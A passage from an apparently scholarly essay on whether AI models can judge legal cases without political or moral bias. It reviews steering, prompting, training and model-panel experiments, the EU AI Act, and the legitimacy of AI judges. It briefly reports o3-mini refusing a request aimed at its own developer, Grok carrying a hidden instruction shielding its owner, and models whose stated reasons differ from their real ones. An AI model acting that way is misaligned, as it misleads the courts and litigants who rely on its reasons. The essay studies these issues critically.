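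Tam's results suggest that party politics overlaps with law in the same way. Tam broke the partisan activations down into narrower features that each respond to a particular kind of text. One of the strongest Democratic features responded to language about voting rights, and one of the strongest Republican features responded to complaints about the government on subjects including censorship and immigration enforcement. Courts decide cases on all these subjects, so removing the features might make a model less partisan but also worse at recognising a voting-rights claim.

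Legal concepts can also overlap with one another. In the smallest model that Zhang and Ashley studied, the same feature was the best single sign both that someone could have discovered a secret by taking the product apart and that the defendant had done so. Suppressing the feature to correct a mistake about one fact could cause a mistake about the other.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a much broader overlap. They gave 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", to Qwen2.5-14B and found the main direction along which its activations varied as it supported or opposed them. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.995 with positions along a direction that separated true from false statements about the alphabet. Steering the model along the first direction also changed its answers to factual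 questions and the reasons it gave. To defend a wrong answer about whether "ice" comes before "house", it wrote that i comes before h. On a question about toads and frogs, it emphasised their differences when steered towards "no" and their biological relationship when steered towards "yes".

The direction may mostly represent a readiness to agree, since supporting a policy and accepting a fact both involve saying yes. If so, the overlap doesn't show that the model confuses what is good with what is true. But the experiment shows that changing the activations can produce both a verdict and an argument for it. If a political leaning worked in the same way, the model's opinion could give a respectable legal argument for whichever side the leaning favoured.

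It may be possible to weaken a model's moral reaction where the law excludes it without weakening it where the law requires it. An experimenter could test this with two cases about the same harsh treatment in prison. In one, the prisoner sues under the Eighth Amendment, so cruelty is the legal question. In the other, he has missed a filing deadline that allows no exceptions, so cruelty is irrelevant. A successful intervention would make the harshness of the treatment affect the model's decision less in the second case and just as much as before in the first. In *Riggs*, the experimenter would have to choose between Gray's and Earl's views of the law before she could define success. Removing the model's refusal to reward a murderer would correct it on Gray's view but damage it on Earl's.

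## Can instructions, doctrine or further training bind a model to the law?

Removing a political direction from a model requires access to its weights, which the companies behind the leading commercial models don't publish. A court that uses one of these models can still change the prompt by adding legal doctrine, naming a theory of interpretation, or describing the kind of judge it wants. It can also consult several models. Developers can train a model on a written statement of the values it should follow. All of these remedies can change a model's rulings without necessarily making them more lawful.

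### Doctrine in the prompt

A human judge has to justify her ruling in accepted legal categories, which may stop her from reaching some results she would like. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, tested whether the same requirement restrains language models. They point out that most other restraints on judges don't apply to models, because a model has no prospect of promotion and no reputation among colleagues to protect.

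Their cases came from the European Court of Human Rights and concerned Article 11 of the European Convention, which protects freedom of assembly. The Court asks whether Article 11 covers the conduct, whether the state interfered with it, and whether the interference was justified. A justified interference must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim such as public safety, and be "necessary in a democratic society". That last requirement is a standard, and a judge can hardly apply it without weighing the value of a protest against the disruption it causes.

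Engel and colleagues gave seven models the facts of 13 recent cases, using summaries that the Court's staff prepare before the judges rule. In one summary, printed as an example, Turkish police used water cannon on demonstrators who hadn't notified the authorities, and one of the applicants broke her hip. The prompt told the model that it was the Court and asked whether the state had violated Article 11. An answer counted as correct if it matched the real judgment, so the scores measured how well the models predicted the Court's rulings, even though the prompt asked them to decide the cases.

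Each model worked under six conditions. In the first it received only the facts, and in the second it also received an outline of the doctrine with 16 questions to consider. The other four used retrieval, which looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. One searched the Court's guide to Article 11 and added up to 20 passages. Another turned the guide into a network that linked each legal test to its questions and precedents, and followed the links that seemed relevant to the case. The remaining two combined the passages and the network, one by placing them side by side and the other by having GPT-5 merge them into an outline of the case.

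| Added to the facts | All seven models | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 (high reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 77% | 64% | 85% |
| Outline of the doctrine | 75% | 77% | 77% | 92% |
| Passages from the guide | 80% | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Network of tests and precedents | 87% | 92% | 87% | 85% |
| Both, side by side | 90% | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| Both, merged by GPT-5 | 96% | 100% | 85% | 100% |

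Engel and colleagues conclude that doctrine has a strong guiding effect. But the simplest version of the remedy, giving the models the structure of the doctrine and telling them to work through it, raised agreement with the Court by only 2 points, which chance could easily explain. The models had probably already learned the structure in training. A model can also answer all 16 questions in order and still rule for either side when it reaches "necessary in a democratic society".

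Retrieval had larger effects, but their direction varied by model. With passages from the guide, GPT-4o went from 10 correct answers to 13, while GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting fell from 11 to 7. If doctrine strictly bound models, the results of two models reading the same guide should have moved closer together. A drop of four cases is limited evidence, and the paper's 4,914 observations all come from the same 13 disputes. Still, a court couldn't assume that adding the right legal texts would improve the particular model it used.

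### What agreement with Strasbourg measures

Only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had training cutoffs before all 13 judgments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the Court in every case without any legal materials, and it may have memorized the results. Engel and colleagues reply that memorization can't explain why adding doctrine changed the scores. That is right, but the added doctrine may have contained the answers. The guide is a 2025 edition and the judgments date from after October 2023, so the guide could describe some of the test cases. GPT-5, which wrote the merged outlines, had training data up to September 2024 and could have included information about the cases from that data, although its instructions forbade predictions.

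The paper also doesn't report how many of the 13 judgments found a violation. If all of them did, a model that always ruled against the state would score 100%, and the rise from 73% to 96% would mean that retrieval had made the models more favourable to protesters. The law might require that, but the figures would be the same if the retrieved passages had only strengthened a leaning the models already had. Rewriting the guide to give states more latitude would help to show which explanation is right, as reversing the precedent would in the courier's case.

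The quality of the opinions wouldn't have revealed the wrong rulings either. Engel and colleagues had several models grade each opinion on qualities such as accuracy, depth and use of precedent. Higher-graded opinions were more likely to match the Court's result when they were written from the facts alone, but this relationship disappeared, and may have reversed, when the models writing them also received passages from the guide. Those passages led the opinions to cite more law, which made wrong rulings hard to tell from right ones.

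Merging the materials into an outline gives another model influence over the decision. GPT-5 rated each legal question as critical, important or routine and listed the ones likely to decide the case. It left the answers to the other model, but in a hard case the choice of question can matter as much as the answer. In *Riggs*, rating "Did the will meet the formalities?" as critical would lead toward Gray's dissent, while rating "What was the statute for?" as critical would lead toward Earl's opinion. Any values that affected GPT-5's ratings would then affect every model that used its outline.

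None of the six conditions varied the protesters' politics, so the experiment did not directly test for political lean. A model could agree with Strasbourg in all 13 cases and still be more likely to find a violation when the protesters' cause fits its political lean. Engel and colleagues also worry that lawyers will write submissions designed to sway an AI clerk, but they used neutral summaries, so the experiment did not test this.

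### A judge's philosophy

A court could tell a model how to read the law instead of giving it more law. Coan and Surden tried this with originalism, but the result was fragile, since a longer description of the method reversed the ruling on abortion. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a much more detailed description of a judge's views. Its test, LePhilBench, covers 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one opinion for the Court and one dissent that answers the main legal question the opposite way.

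With a law professor's help, they wrote fourteen questions about a judge's approach, such as whether she follows the text of a statute or its purpose, whether the meaning of the Constitution is fixed, and whether courts should defer to elected officials. A model labelled each justice's earlier opinions on all fourteen questions, and the average labels became the justice's profile. Ten models from 2026 then read the facts of a case and an unnamed justice's profile, and predicted how that justice had answered the legal question. Each model did this once for the justice who wrote the Court's opinion and once for the justice who wrote the dissent.

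Zheng and colleagues also ran the test without profiles. This made the prompts for the two justices identical, and because the correct answers were opposite, accuracy had to be 50%. The models gave the Court's answer 90.9% of the time on average, ranging from 77% for Qwen3.7-Flash to 97% for Claude Opus 5. Always giving the more common answer, yes or no, would have matched the Court only 57% of the time.

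Memorisation is the most likely explanation, and Zheng and colleagues give it themselves. The Court had decided all the cases by June 2025, and newspapers and law reviews had discussed many of them. The facts and questions came from Oyez, a public website that also reports the outcomes. Some of the agreement may reflect good legal judgement, or an ability to guess what the current justices will do. But 91% is a suspiciously high score on cases that all divided the Court.

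Remembering a case's outcome can keep a model from applying a particular philosophy. When given profiles of the judges' approaches, the models correctly predicted the answer of the judge who wrote the Court's opinion 82.9% of the time, but the dissenter's answer only 40.6% of the time. In most cases, a model with a description of the dissenter's approach still gave the majority's answer. The profiles raised overall accuracy by 11.7 points, to 61.7%, with gains ranging from 1.5 points for GPT-5.6-Luna to 21.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

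The formula from the courier's case can roughly separate the two influences, where b is the tendency to give the Court's recorded answer and m is the effect of the judge's profile. The models gave the Court's answer 82.9% of the time with one profile and 59.4% with the other, so b is about 0.98 and m is about 0.60. On average, the tendency to give the Court's answer was stronger than the effect of the fourteen facts in the profile.

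Memory is only part of the problem. If b were zero and m stayed at 0.60, the models would still predict only about 65% of the answers correctly. Either they make little use of a profile or a profile contains little information about a particular vote. The second explanation is quite plausible, because two committed textualists can read the same statute differently. Zheng and colleagues report no human predictions from the same profiles, so it is hard to say how much better a lawyer would do.

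The profiles may also help partly by revealing the justice's politics. One of the fourteen questions asks whether the law should favour limited government and traditional values or active government and progressive change. Removing it reduced the gain only slightly, from about 12 points to 10. But several of the remaining questions, such as whether the law may treat groups differently to correct past disadvantages, also divide American conservatives from liberals. A model could infer the justice's party from those answers and predict a party-line vote, or it might even recognise the justice. Zheng and colleagues suggest testing unfamiliar cases and invented profiles, which would help with both problems.

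In ordinary litigation the outcome doesn't exist yet, so a model can't have memorized it. That should make a philosophy easier to apply than it was on LePhilBench. But the model may still have its own leanings, and an instruction as weak as these profiles might not overcome them.

### Assigning an ideology

Some instructions change verdicts quite reliably. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play American jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed. GPT-5.4 also wrote twelve juror profiles spread evenly from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Each simulated juror picked a verdict from a list of possible charges, which an expert had rated for severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

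Conservative jurors chose the most severe verdicts and liberal jurors the least severe, with neutral jurors in between. All twelve saw the same evidence, and no model could have memorised the outcome of an invented case, so the profiles must have caused the difference. After hearing from the defendant, the jurors were also generally more lenient toward defendants whose background suited their own politics. One juror played by GPT-5 mini explained that, "as a mother", she felt deep compassion for the accused. GPT-4o had dismissed sympathetic facts as irrelevant when asked to act as an appeal judge, so models evidently behave quite differently when asked to play a juror with a family and a political history.

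These results are not a good measure of the models' own politics. Wu's prompt included the sentence "Your role background may affect your decision", and the profiles described each juror's likely perspective. In the one Wu prints, a young woman who had attended Black Lives Matter protests was "likely to emphasize defendant rights", so a model that made her lenient was following the prompt's suggestion. Wu also did not test the models without a profile, so the results don't show how far playing a conservative or a liberal moved a model from its usual verdicts.

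The neutral jurors don't solve this problem. Their verdicts lay between those of the conservatives and the liberals, but they depended on GPT-5.4's description of a moderate American and on each of the 20 models' predictions of how such a person would vote. A court that told its system to be politically moderate would rely on the same guesses, replacing any leanings the model had with the model's estimate of the political centre.

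Real judges tell jurors to put their prejudices aside, which is the opposite of Wu's instruction. The experiment would be more useful to courts if the jurors kept their profiles but were told not to let their background influence the verdict. If conservative and liberal jurors still disagreed, courts would have reason to doubt that a similar warning could stop a judge's stored user profile from influencing the model.

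### Written values

An instruction in a prompt competes with everything the model learned earlier. Developers can also try to change what it learned. In the original form of constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, the developer starts with a list of written principles. As He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, one copy of the model answers, another criticises the answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle, and the first revises it. The developer trains a new model on the revised answers. That model then writes pairs of answers, a model judges which fits a principle better, and further training makes the new model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer.

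Anthropic has since moved from a simple list of principles toward explaining to the model why it should act in certain ways, according to Nolan (2026), reporting in *Fortune*. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) presents a choice between clear rules and good judgment, much like the choice between rules and standards in law. Clear rules are easier to check, while judgment is better suited to situations nobody foresaw. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, observes that many parts of the document are broad principles, although it also defines terms, ranks priorities and sets some hard constraints.

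A model trained to interpret its instructions by their purpose may interpret statutes the same way, which would make its rulings more like Earl's than Gray's. This is speculation, since no experiment has compared legal rulings before and after training on a document like Anthropic's constitution. But the possibility matters because Anthropic wrote the constitution for a general assistant. Anthropic says it covers its mainline models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A developer could therefore write a different document for a model meant for courts, perhaps one that gave much more weight to precedent and much less to being helpful.

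Shared values settle few hard cases. Anthropic's Amanda Askell told Axios (2026), for *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, that people across cultures have a kind of shared ethics despite their disagreements. For example, they dislike being manipulated and like being respected. She may well be right, but agreeing that people deserve respect wouldn't have settled the dispute over the Palmer will. The judges all disapproved of the grandson poisoning his grandfather, but they disagreed about whether a court or the legislature should deal with the consequences.

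OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. It ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the business that deploys the model, then those of the user. This order would appeal to a court running its own system, because the court's instruction to follow binding precedent would outrank a litigant's request. But that instruction would not outrank OpenAI's rules, so the court would need to know whether any of those rules could affect a ruling.

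Publishing a document also doesn't ensure that the model follows it. Anthropic says that its constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to it. A litigant who finds a fair-sounding principle in the document still has no evidence that the principle affected her case.

### Hard cases about the rules for models

Value documents are written in general words, so they have the problems that Hart and Fuller found in the rule about vehicles in the park. A study by He and colleagues illustrates this with GPT-4 and the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and that a couple wanted to go down to the lobby. It shut the doors and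 kept them inside. When told that some time had passed, GPT-4 let the couple out under the same laws, reasoning that holding them any longer would do more harm than good.

Some principles also conflict. In one exercise, about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for a model. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that developers should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Legal systems deal with such conflicts by ranking some laws above others, binding later decisions to earlier ones and letting higher courts correct lower ones. He and colleagues argue that the training process has no equivalent, so a model may resolve the same ambiguity differently each time and pass the inconsistency on to the model it helps to train.

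They propose two remedies. One is to rewrite an ambiguous principle until different interpreters agree on how it applies, as an agency might issue detailed regulations under a vague statute. The other is to keep the principle as written but tell the interpreter how to read it, as courts do with canons of construction. They tested both on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and report that each significantly reduced disagreement among a panel of interpreters.

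He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy, which is zero when the whole panel agrees and highest when it splits evenly. For a yes-or-no question, where p is the share of the panel answering yes:

H = -p·log₂ p - (1 - p)·log₂(1 - p)

A panel of ten that divides five to five has an entropy of 1, and one that divides nine to one has an entropy of about 0.47. Entropy shows how much a panel agrees, but not whether the agreed reading is a good one. If New York had amended its wills statute in 1880 to say whether murderers may inherit, the entropy of any panel reading it would have fallen to nearly zero, whichever answer the amendment gave. Rewriting the rule decides the hard case in advance, and whoever rewrites it makes the value judgement.

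Canons can reintroduce the original disagreement. He and colleagues consider the absurdity doctrine, which lets a court disregard a provision if applying it would produce a result no reasonable person could endorse. Earl could have decided *Riggs* on that ground in a paragraph, but Gray, who was presumably a reasonable person, endorsed the result of applying the statute. A model told to apply the doctrine would need a threshold for how bad an outcome must be to count as absurd, and that threshold would probably come from its training.

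### Training for political balance

Anthropic and OpenAI have published tests of whether their models are politically even-handed. Testers usually send a model requests with opposite political slants, such as requests to defend each party's health policy, and have another model grade whether the answers are equally fair and helpful. A developer can then train the model to do better. This training may work quickly, at least on the surface, as it did when Bhatia and colleagues trained a small Llama model on a cautious chatbot's conversations.

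Neutrality in conversation is a poor guide to judging. An assistant can describe both sides of the abortion debate and stop, but a judge has to rule for one party. Correct rulings also don't have to favour each political side equally often. If the precedents favour the conservative party in seven of ten disputes, a model that ruled for each side five times would look balanced but decide at least two cases wrongly.

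A developer could instead train a model to follow the law. She could write thousands of invented disputes, each in several versions, and reward the model when its ruling changes with the precedent but not with the party's politics. This should work well for clear rules, where anyone can check whether the ruling changed correctly. In a hard case, she would first have to decide how much weight the precedent deserves. If she rewarded only strict obedience, she would train the model to favor Gray's view of law, and it might apply that view in courts that don't share it.

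### Several models on one case

Appeal courts sit in panels partly so that one judge's peculiarities don't decide a case. A court could similarly use a panel of models from different developers. The benefit depends on whether the models make mistakes independently.

If three models each answer clear legal questions correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. All three are wrong in only 0.8% of cases, so a unanimous answer is right more than 98% of the time. But if a widespread mistake in their training text misleads all three in 15% of cases, and their other errors are independent, the majority is right only 84% of the time and a unanimous answer about 83%, even though each model is still right 80% of the time. A unanimous answer then looks as convincing as before but is only slightly more reliable than a single model's.

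Buying models from different companies gives only limited protection, because developers train on much of the same text. The six models Arbel and Hoffman tested made some of the same mistakes about contracts. All ten models tested on LePhilBench leaned toward the Supreme Court's recorded answer. A panel of them would usually have been unanimous, but their agreement would have been as much evidence that they had learned the same answer in training as that the answer was legally sound.

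A shared prompt can have the same effect. Given only the facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the Strasbourg court in all 13 of Engel and colleagues' cases, while Gemini 3 Pro matched it in only 5, so the two models disagreed about 8 cases. After both read GPT-5's merged outlines, they disagreed about only 2. The outlines may have corrected Gemini's mistakes, but the models' answers were no longer independent, and a flaw in an outline could have misled both.

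Disagreement is usually more informative, provided that each model has run often enough to rule out chance. If one model rules for the daughters in 95% of runs and another in 10%, and this survives rewording and reordering, the models differ in some stable way. One may have misread the law, which a lawyer could find by checking the authorities. If both have read it correctly, the case is probably hard, and the court knows that the choice of model would decide it. He et al. similarly treat disagreement as a sign that a rule is ambiguous.

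Wu's simulated jurors show why the source of disagreement matters. The most common verdict in a case received an average of only 64.5% of the votes across all models, profiles and versions of the case, and just 3 of the 500 cases were unanimous. Some of that variety came from differences between models, but much of it could have come from the twelve assigned ideologies, the changes to the defendants' backgrounds, and the long lists of charges. If a court assembled a panel by giving one model several political profiles, most of the resulting disagreement would come from the court's own instructions.

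Taking a vote among models doesn't remove their values from a hard case. In Rizner and Krzus's study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave nearly opposite advice, so the majority on a panel of three would depend on who chose the third model. A stable split is more useful as a reason to send the case to a human judge, along with the strongest opinion on each side.

This procedure would miss hard cases on which the models agree. A panel of models asked about *Riggs* today would probably rule unanimously for the daughters, because all of them would have learned from the same commentary.

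## Is it legitimate to let such a system decide?

Courts and arbitrators already let AI systems do part of the deciding. In the best-documented arrangements, a person still signs the decision, but the arrangements differ in how much that person does and whether the parties agreed to involve an AI system.

### What judges and arbitrators delegate now

Judge Newsom consulted models in two published opinions in 2024. The later one, in *United States v. Deleon*, concerned a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier and received a longer sentence because he had "physically restrained" a victim. According to *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025), Newsom asked three models several times for the ordinary meaning of the phrase. Their definitions consistently required physical force, applied through bodily contact or some device. This agreed with the dictionaries and Newsom's own intuition,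 and he concluded that the longer sentence should not have applied. Both opinions were concurrences, which give one judge's separate reasons for accepting the court's result, so neither changed who won.

*Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) describes *Ross v. United States*, a Washington, D.C., case in which the court's opinion rejected ChatGPT as a guide to common knowledge, while a dissenting judge used its answers to support his position. The paper also mentions a court in China whose judges use models to generate full opinions in civil and commercial cases.

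The American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR) lets an AI system do most of the work in some construction disputes. In arbitration, a private decision-maker settles a dispute instead of a court. AAA-ICDR (2025) announced the AI arbitrator in November 2025 for disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Both parties must opt in. The system summarises their submissions, and they check the summary. According to a one-page guide from AAA-ICDR (2025), the system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. AAA-ICDR (2025) said in an earlier announcement that it had trained the system on its own arbitrators' reasoning. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, puts the number of awards used for training at more than 1,500.

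The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both courts and arbitration. Its operative text, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, lists systems that help judges interpret or apply the law as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that high-risk does not mean prohibited. Under *Recital 61*, the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity", but recitals explain a law's purpose and don't impose duties on their own. Developers of a high-risk system must assess its risks and make sure that it is accurate and that people can oversee it. A court that let a system issue rulings with no human oversight would therefore find it hard to comply. A developer also can't avoid the duties just by adding a human reviewer.

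These duties don't apply yet. Arthur Cox, another law firm, reports that they were due to start on 2 August 2026 and that the Commission agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The postponement became law in July.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of how the Act treats particular tools.

| What the tool does | Treatment |
|---|---|
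| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk |
| Drafts decisions in small claims | High-risk |
| Suggests which precedents apply to the facts, and how | High-risk |
| Searches case law by keyword or ordinary-language question | Exempt |
| Checks a judge's finished draft for facts she overlooked | Exempt |
| Assigns cases to judges by workload | Not covered |

Finding law will be hard to separate from interpreting it. A judge could type the facts of her case into an exempt search engine, and the order of the results would affect which precedents she read. Whether a system counts as high-risk also depends on the purpose for which its developer offers it, so a judge who asks a general-purpose chatbot what a phrase means, as Newsom did, may be using a tool that nobody has classified as high-risk.

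### Judging a system by its output

Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) argued that courts should accept a program that could write competent legal opinions, however it worked inside. No program could do so at the time. In the test he proposed, a program and, say, ten average judges decide the same ten cases, and a panel of experts reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do. Volokh chose average judges because the program would replace them. A program meant for the Supreme Court would have to match respected appeal judges.

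Volokh expected courts to begin with AI systems that draft opinions for judges to edit. If the judges almost never had to change the drafts, the court could promote the system to judge, as a law firm promotes an associate to partner. He thought that making an AI system a judge would generally require constitutional amendments in the United States, since the federal Constitution assumes that judges are human.

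Volokh's approach answers some objections quickly. Critics say that a machine can't be compassionate or truly follow a rule. He replies that litigants need compassionate and lawful judgments, and that the panel can score the opinions for those qualities. Where the law is clear, his approach is hard to fault. For example, it hardly matters whether a system understands time if it works out filing deadlines more accurately than court staff.

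Choosing a model by contest works less well in hard cases. Ten evaluators who agreed with Gray would pass a model that let Elmer inherit, and ten who agreed with Earl would fail it. Volokh accepts that different panels would choose different models, and suggests that elected politicians could serve on the panel for the highest courts. But then the winner is the model that shares the evaluators' values, and its win doesn't show that it has kept values out of its rulings.

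Good writing can also persuade. When Engel and colleagues gave models passages from a legal guide, the better-graded opinions were no longer more likely to match the real court's result. Volokh's test would be better if the panel read the same system's best opposing opinion before being asked whether the first opinion persuades them.

Ten cases are also too few to reveal an occasional bias. If a model's training values change its ruling in 5% of cases, there is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that none of the ten test cases is affected. Even an affected opinion might look sound on its own. Framing pairs would be more likely to expose the bias, and Volokh recommends a test of this kind for prejudice.

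The rule for promotion has another weakness. Judges may rarely revise drafts because the drafts are good, or because the judges are busy and have come to trust the system. A court could find out which by secretly inserting drafts with serious mistakes and counting how many the judges catch.

### Cost, delay and consistency

Many people can't afford the present system. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that low-income Americans get too little legal help, or none, with more than 90% of their substantial civil legal problems. Cheaper rulings could help some of them. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) gives projected savings of 20–35% in time and 30–50% in cost for the AAA's AI arbitrator, but these are forecasts, and they concern construction firms rather than tenants facing eviction.

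Someone who can't afford a lawyer may also benefit more from a system that helps her prepare her case than from one that decides it. Koenecke and colleagues separate legal tasks, such as finding and drafting documents, from legal judgments, such as deciding who is liable. Most of the savings from automating tasks don't require an AI judge.

Delay is a better argument for automated rulings. When a court has a backlog of many years, people who don't get an imperfect ruling now may not get one while it still matters. A worker owed two months' wages might reasonably prefer a system that is right 90% of the time this week to a judge who is right 95% of the time in four years. This argument is much weaker for constitutional questions, because there are few of them and a court can take its time.

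Consistency is valuable too, because two people with the same claim should get the same result. But a system that applies the same mistaken reading of a statute to everyone is also consistent. The argument that ideology influences human judges too shows that an AI system needn't be free of values to be an improvement, but it doesn't show that any particular system is one.

### Who authorised the developer?

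Curl and colleagues argue that a judge who asks a commercial model what a legal text means hands part of her job to a company that has its own interests and no public mandate. The company can change the model at any time. In 2025 observers found that xAI's Grok 3 had an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's head of engineering said an employee had added the instruction without asking and that the company had since removed it. Curl and colleagues worry that a developer could just as easily train a model to read contracts in favour of the developer's own companies, and that outsiders might never notice.

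They also asked OpenAI's o3-mini for existing laws that could inspire a law aimed at large technology companies like OpenAI. It refused, but answered when they asked about Anthropic instead. A single refusal could be due to chance, though.

Defenders of the practice compare a model to a law clerk, who also researches and drafts for a judge. Curl and colleagues answer that judges choose and employ their clerks, and would object if a clerk took instructions from OpenAI. Others compare a model to a dictionary, but a judge defers less to a dictionary because it can't be used to look up whether a trampoline in a particular garden counts as landscaping.

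These are good objections to using an ordinary commercial chatbot, but a public body could give a different AI system the authority that such a chatbot lacks. A court could run a model with published weights on its own computers, so that the developer couldn't alter it. A legislature could approve the guidelines, have independent experts test the model, and keep the power to withdraw it. Similarly, voters and politicians choose a human judge whose record they can examine, under a procedure that most people accept, without approving each of the judge's values.

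The model would still have leanings from its training, and the legislature might not find them all. But if the legislature has tested the model and can replace it, an undiscovered leaning is more like one in a human judge than one in a chatbot that a judge happened to use. No legislature authorised the models Newsom used, and the AAA's system has only the parties' consent.

### Choices that look like measurements

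Pruss and Allen examine what happens when judges treat a model's answer as a measurement. If every judge used the same model and prompt, the judges' personal biases would influence the answer less. The judges' choices would pass to the people who built the model and wrote the prompt, as the conservation of judgment predicts. Litigants would find those choices harder to see because the answer would look like a fact about language.

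Pruss and Allen's example is an experiment by Engel and McAdams on the rule against vehicles in the park. Engel and McAdams tried various prompts until GPT's estimates of what people count as a vehicle came reasonably close to the results of an existing survey. Pruss and Allen object that this method assumes the survey is right and adjusts the prompts to reproduce it. The objection is fair, though a prompt that matched one survey could still be useful if it also predicted survey results for other words.

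More fundamentally, Pruss and Allen deny that the ordinary meaning of a law is a fact that can be measured. Judges usually define it as what a reasonable reader would understand, so somebody has to decide what is reasonable. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered whether a 1964 ban on discrimination because of sex protected gay and transgender employees. Justices who all claimed to follow the text disagreed, partly over whether attitudes to homosexuality in 1964 were relevant to what the words meant, and no survey or model can settle which context is relevant.

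In their view, even a perfect prediction of public opinion would not be a legal ruling. A judge who decided cases by opinion poll or coin toss would remove her own biases, but she would not be doing her job.

Pruss and Allen also expect "LLM-shopping", in which a judge tries several models and cites the one that agrees with her. If five models each have an independent 30% chance of giving the answer she wants, the chance that at least one does is 1 - 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Real models' answers are not independent, so the chance would usually be lower, but trying different wordings can raise it.

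The best reply is that judges already do this with dictionaries and their own intuitions, and leave less evidence. Pruss and Allen acknowledge that their objection applies to every method of looking for ordinary meaning, not just to models. When a judge publishes the questions put to a model and its answers, as Newsom did, critics can check them, which they can't do with a judge's private sense of what "landscaping" means.

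For disclosure to work, a court would have to publish the exact version of the model, the prompt, the settings and every answer, including the ones it didn't use. It should also choose the model and the wording before seeing any answers. This would make it much harder to shop for a preferred answer. Disclosure would not reveal the model's training values, and Curl and colleagues point out that outsiders can't verify what companies say about them. But if the company still offered that version, the losing party could run the case again with the politics or the precedent reversed and measure any lean herself.

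### If the opinion does not give the real reasons

Volokh wants an AI judge to find the result for which it can write the most persuasive opinion, and then to write that opinion. He doesn't claim that the opinion would explain how the AI reached the result. He thinks human judges often work in much the same way, because they can't reliably tell why they believed a witness or used their discretion in a certain way.

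Tests of faithfulness give reason to expect a gap between a model's stated reasons and its real ones. Whether this matters depends on what people use the model's opinion for. An appeal court can judge from the text whether the ruling is legally defensible, whatever caused the model to make it.

A lawyer who uses the opinion to predict the next case is in a worse position. Suppose a system takes the farm from Elmer and cites the maxim that nobody may profit from his own wrong. A lawyer whose client forged his aunt's signature to get her house will expect the client to lose under the same maxim. But if the system actually ruled against Elmer because of an aversion to murderers, the forger may win, and the opinion will have misled the lawyer.

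Opinions written by human judges can mislead in the same way, but a judge who signed an earlier opinion will remember it, and her colleagues will quote it to her. A model that starts from a fresh prompt has no record of its earlier opinions. A court could add them to the legal materials in each new case and test whether reversing one changes the system's rulings. If it does, the opinions bind the system to some extent, even if they don't describe how it works.

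### The same lean in every courtroom

Judges in a court system have different leanings, whereas a single model would apply the same leanings to every case. Suppose a state has 10,000 disputes a year between landlords and tenants in which the law is unclear. Half of its judges favour tenants and half favour landlords, and each judge's leaning changes the result in 10% of her cases. Tenants then win 500 cases they would otherwise have lost, and landlords win another 500.

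Now the state replaces the judges with one model that favours landlords, and its leaning changes the result in 5% of cases. All 500 people who lose because of it are tenants, although the model looks less biased than the judges because their leanings affected 1,000 results. A tenant's risk of losing because of the decision-maker's leaning is still 5%, while a landlord's has fallen from 5% to zero.

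Someone who cares only about the number of distorted rulings should prefer the model, while someone who cares whether the courts treat tenants as a group fairly should prefer the judges, at least on these numbers. In practice, judges' leanings don't always cancel out, for instance where one party has appointed most of the judges. A model's lean is also easier to measure, and a developer who managed to correct it would correct it in every courtroom at once.

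Faults spread just as widely. Volokh worries that a system might respond to irrelevant words that happened to appear in past winning cases, and that lawyers would learn to include them. If every court used the same system, the trick would work in all of them. He suggests using several separately designed programs and acting only when all or most agree, but models from different companies share too many mistakes for this to solve the problem.

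Uniformity would also remove a way of correcting the law. While the states disagreed about *Riggs*, lawyers and legislators could compare the two approaches. If every state had used the same model in 1889, they would all have had the same answer from the beginning, whether or not it was good.

### Do people think an AI hearing is fair?

People are more likely to obey a court if they think its procedure is fair, so public opinion matters even to someone who judges courts only by results. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that ordinary people rated proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human one. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret, and under some conditions people considered the AI proceeding no less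 fair than a human one. Their doubts seemed to concern the accuracy and thoroughness of the decision more than whether the parties could express their views.

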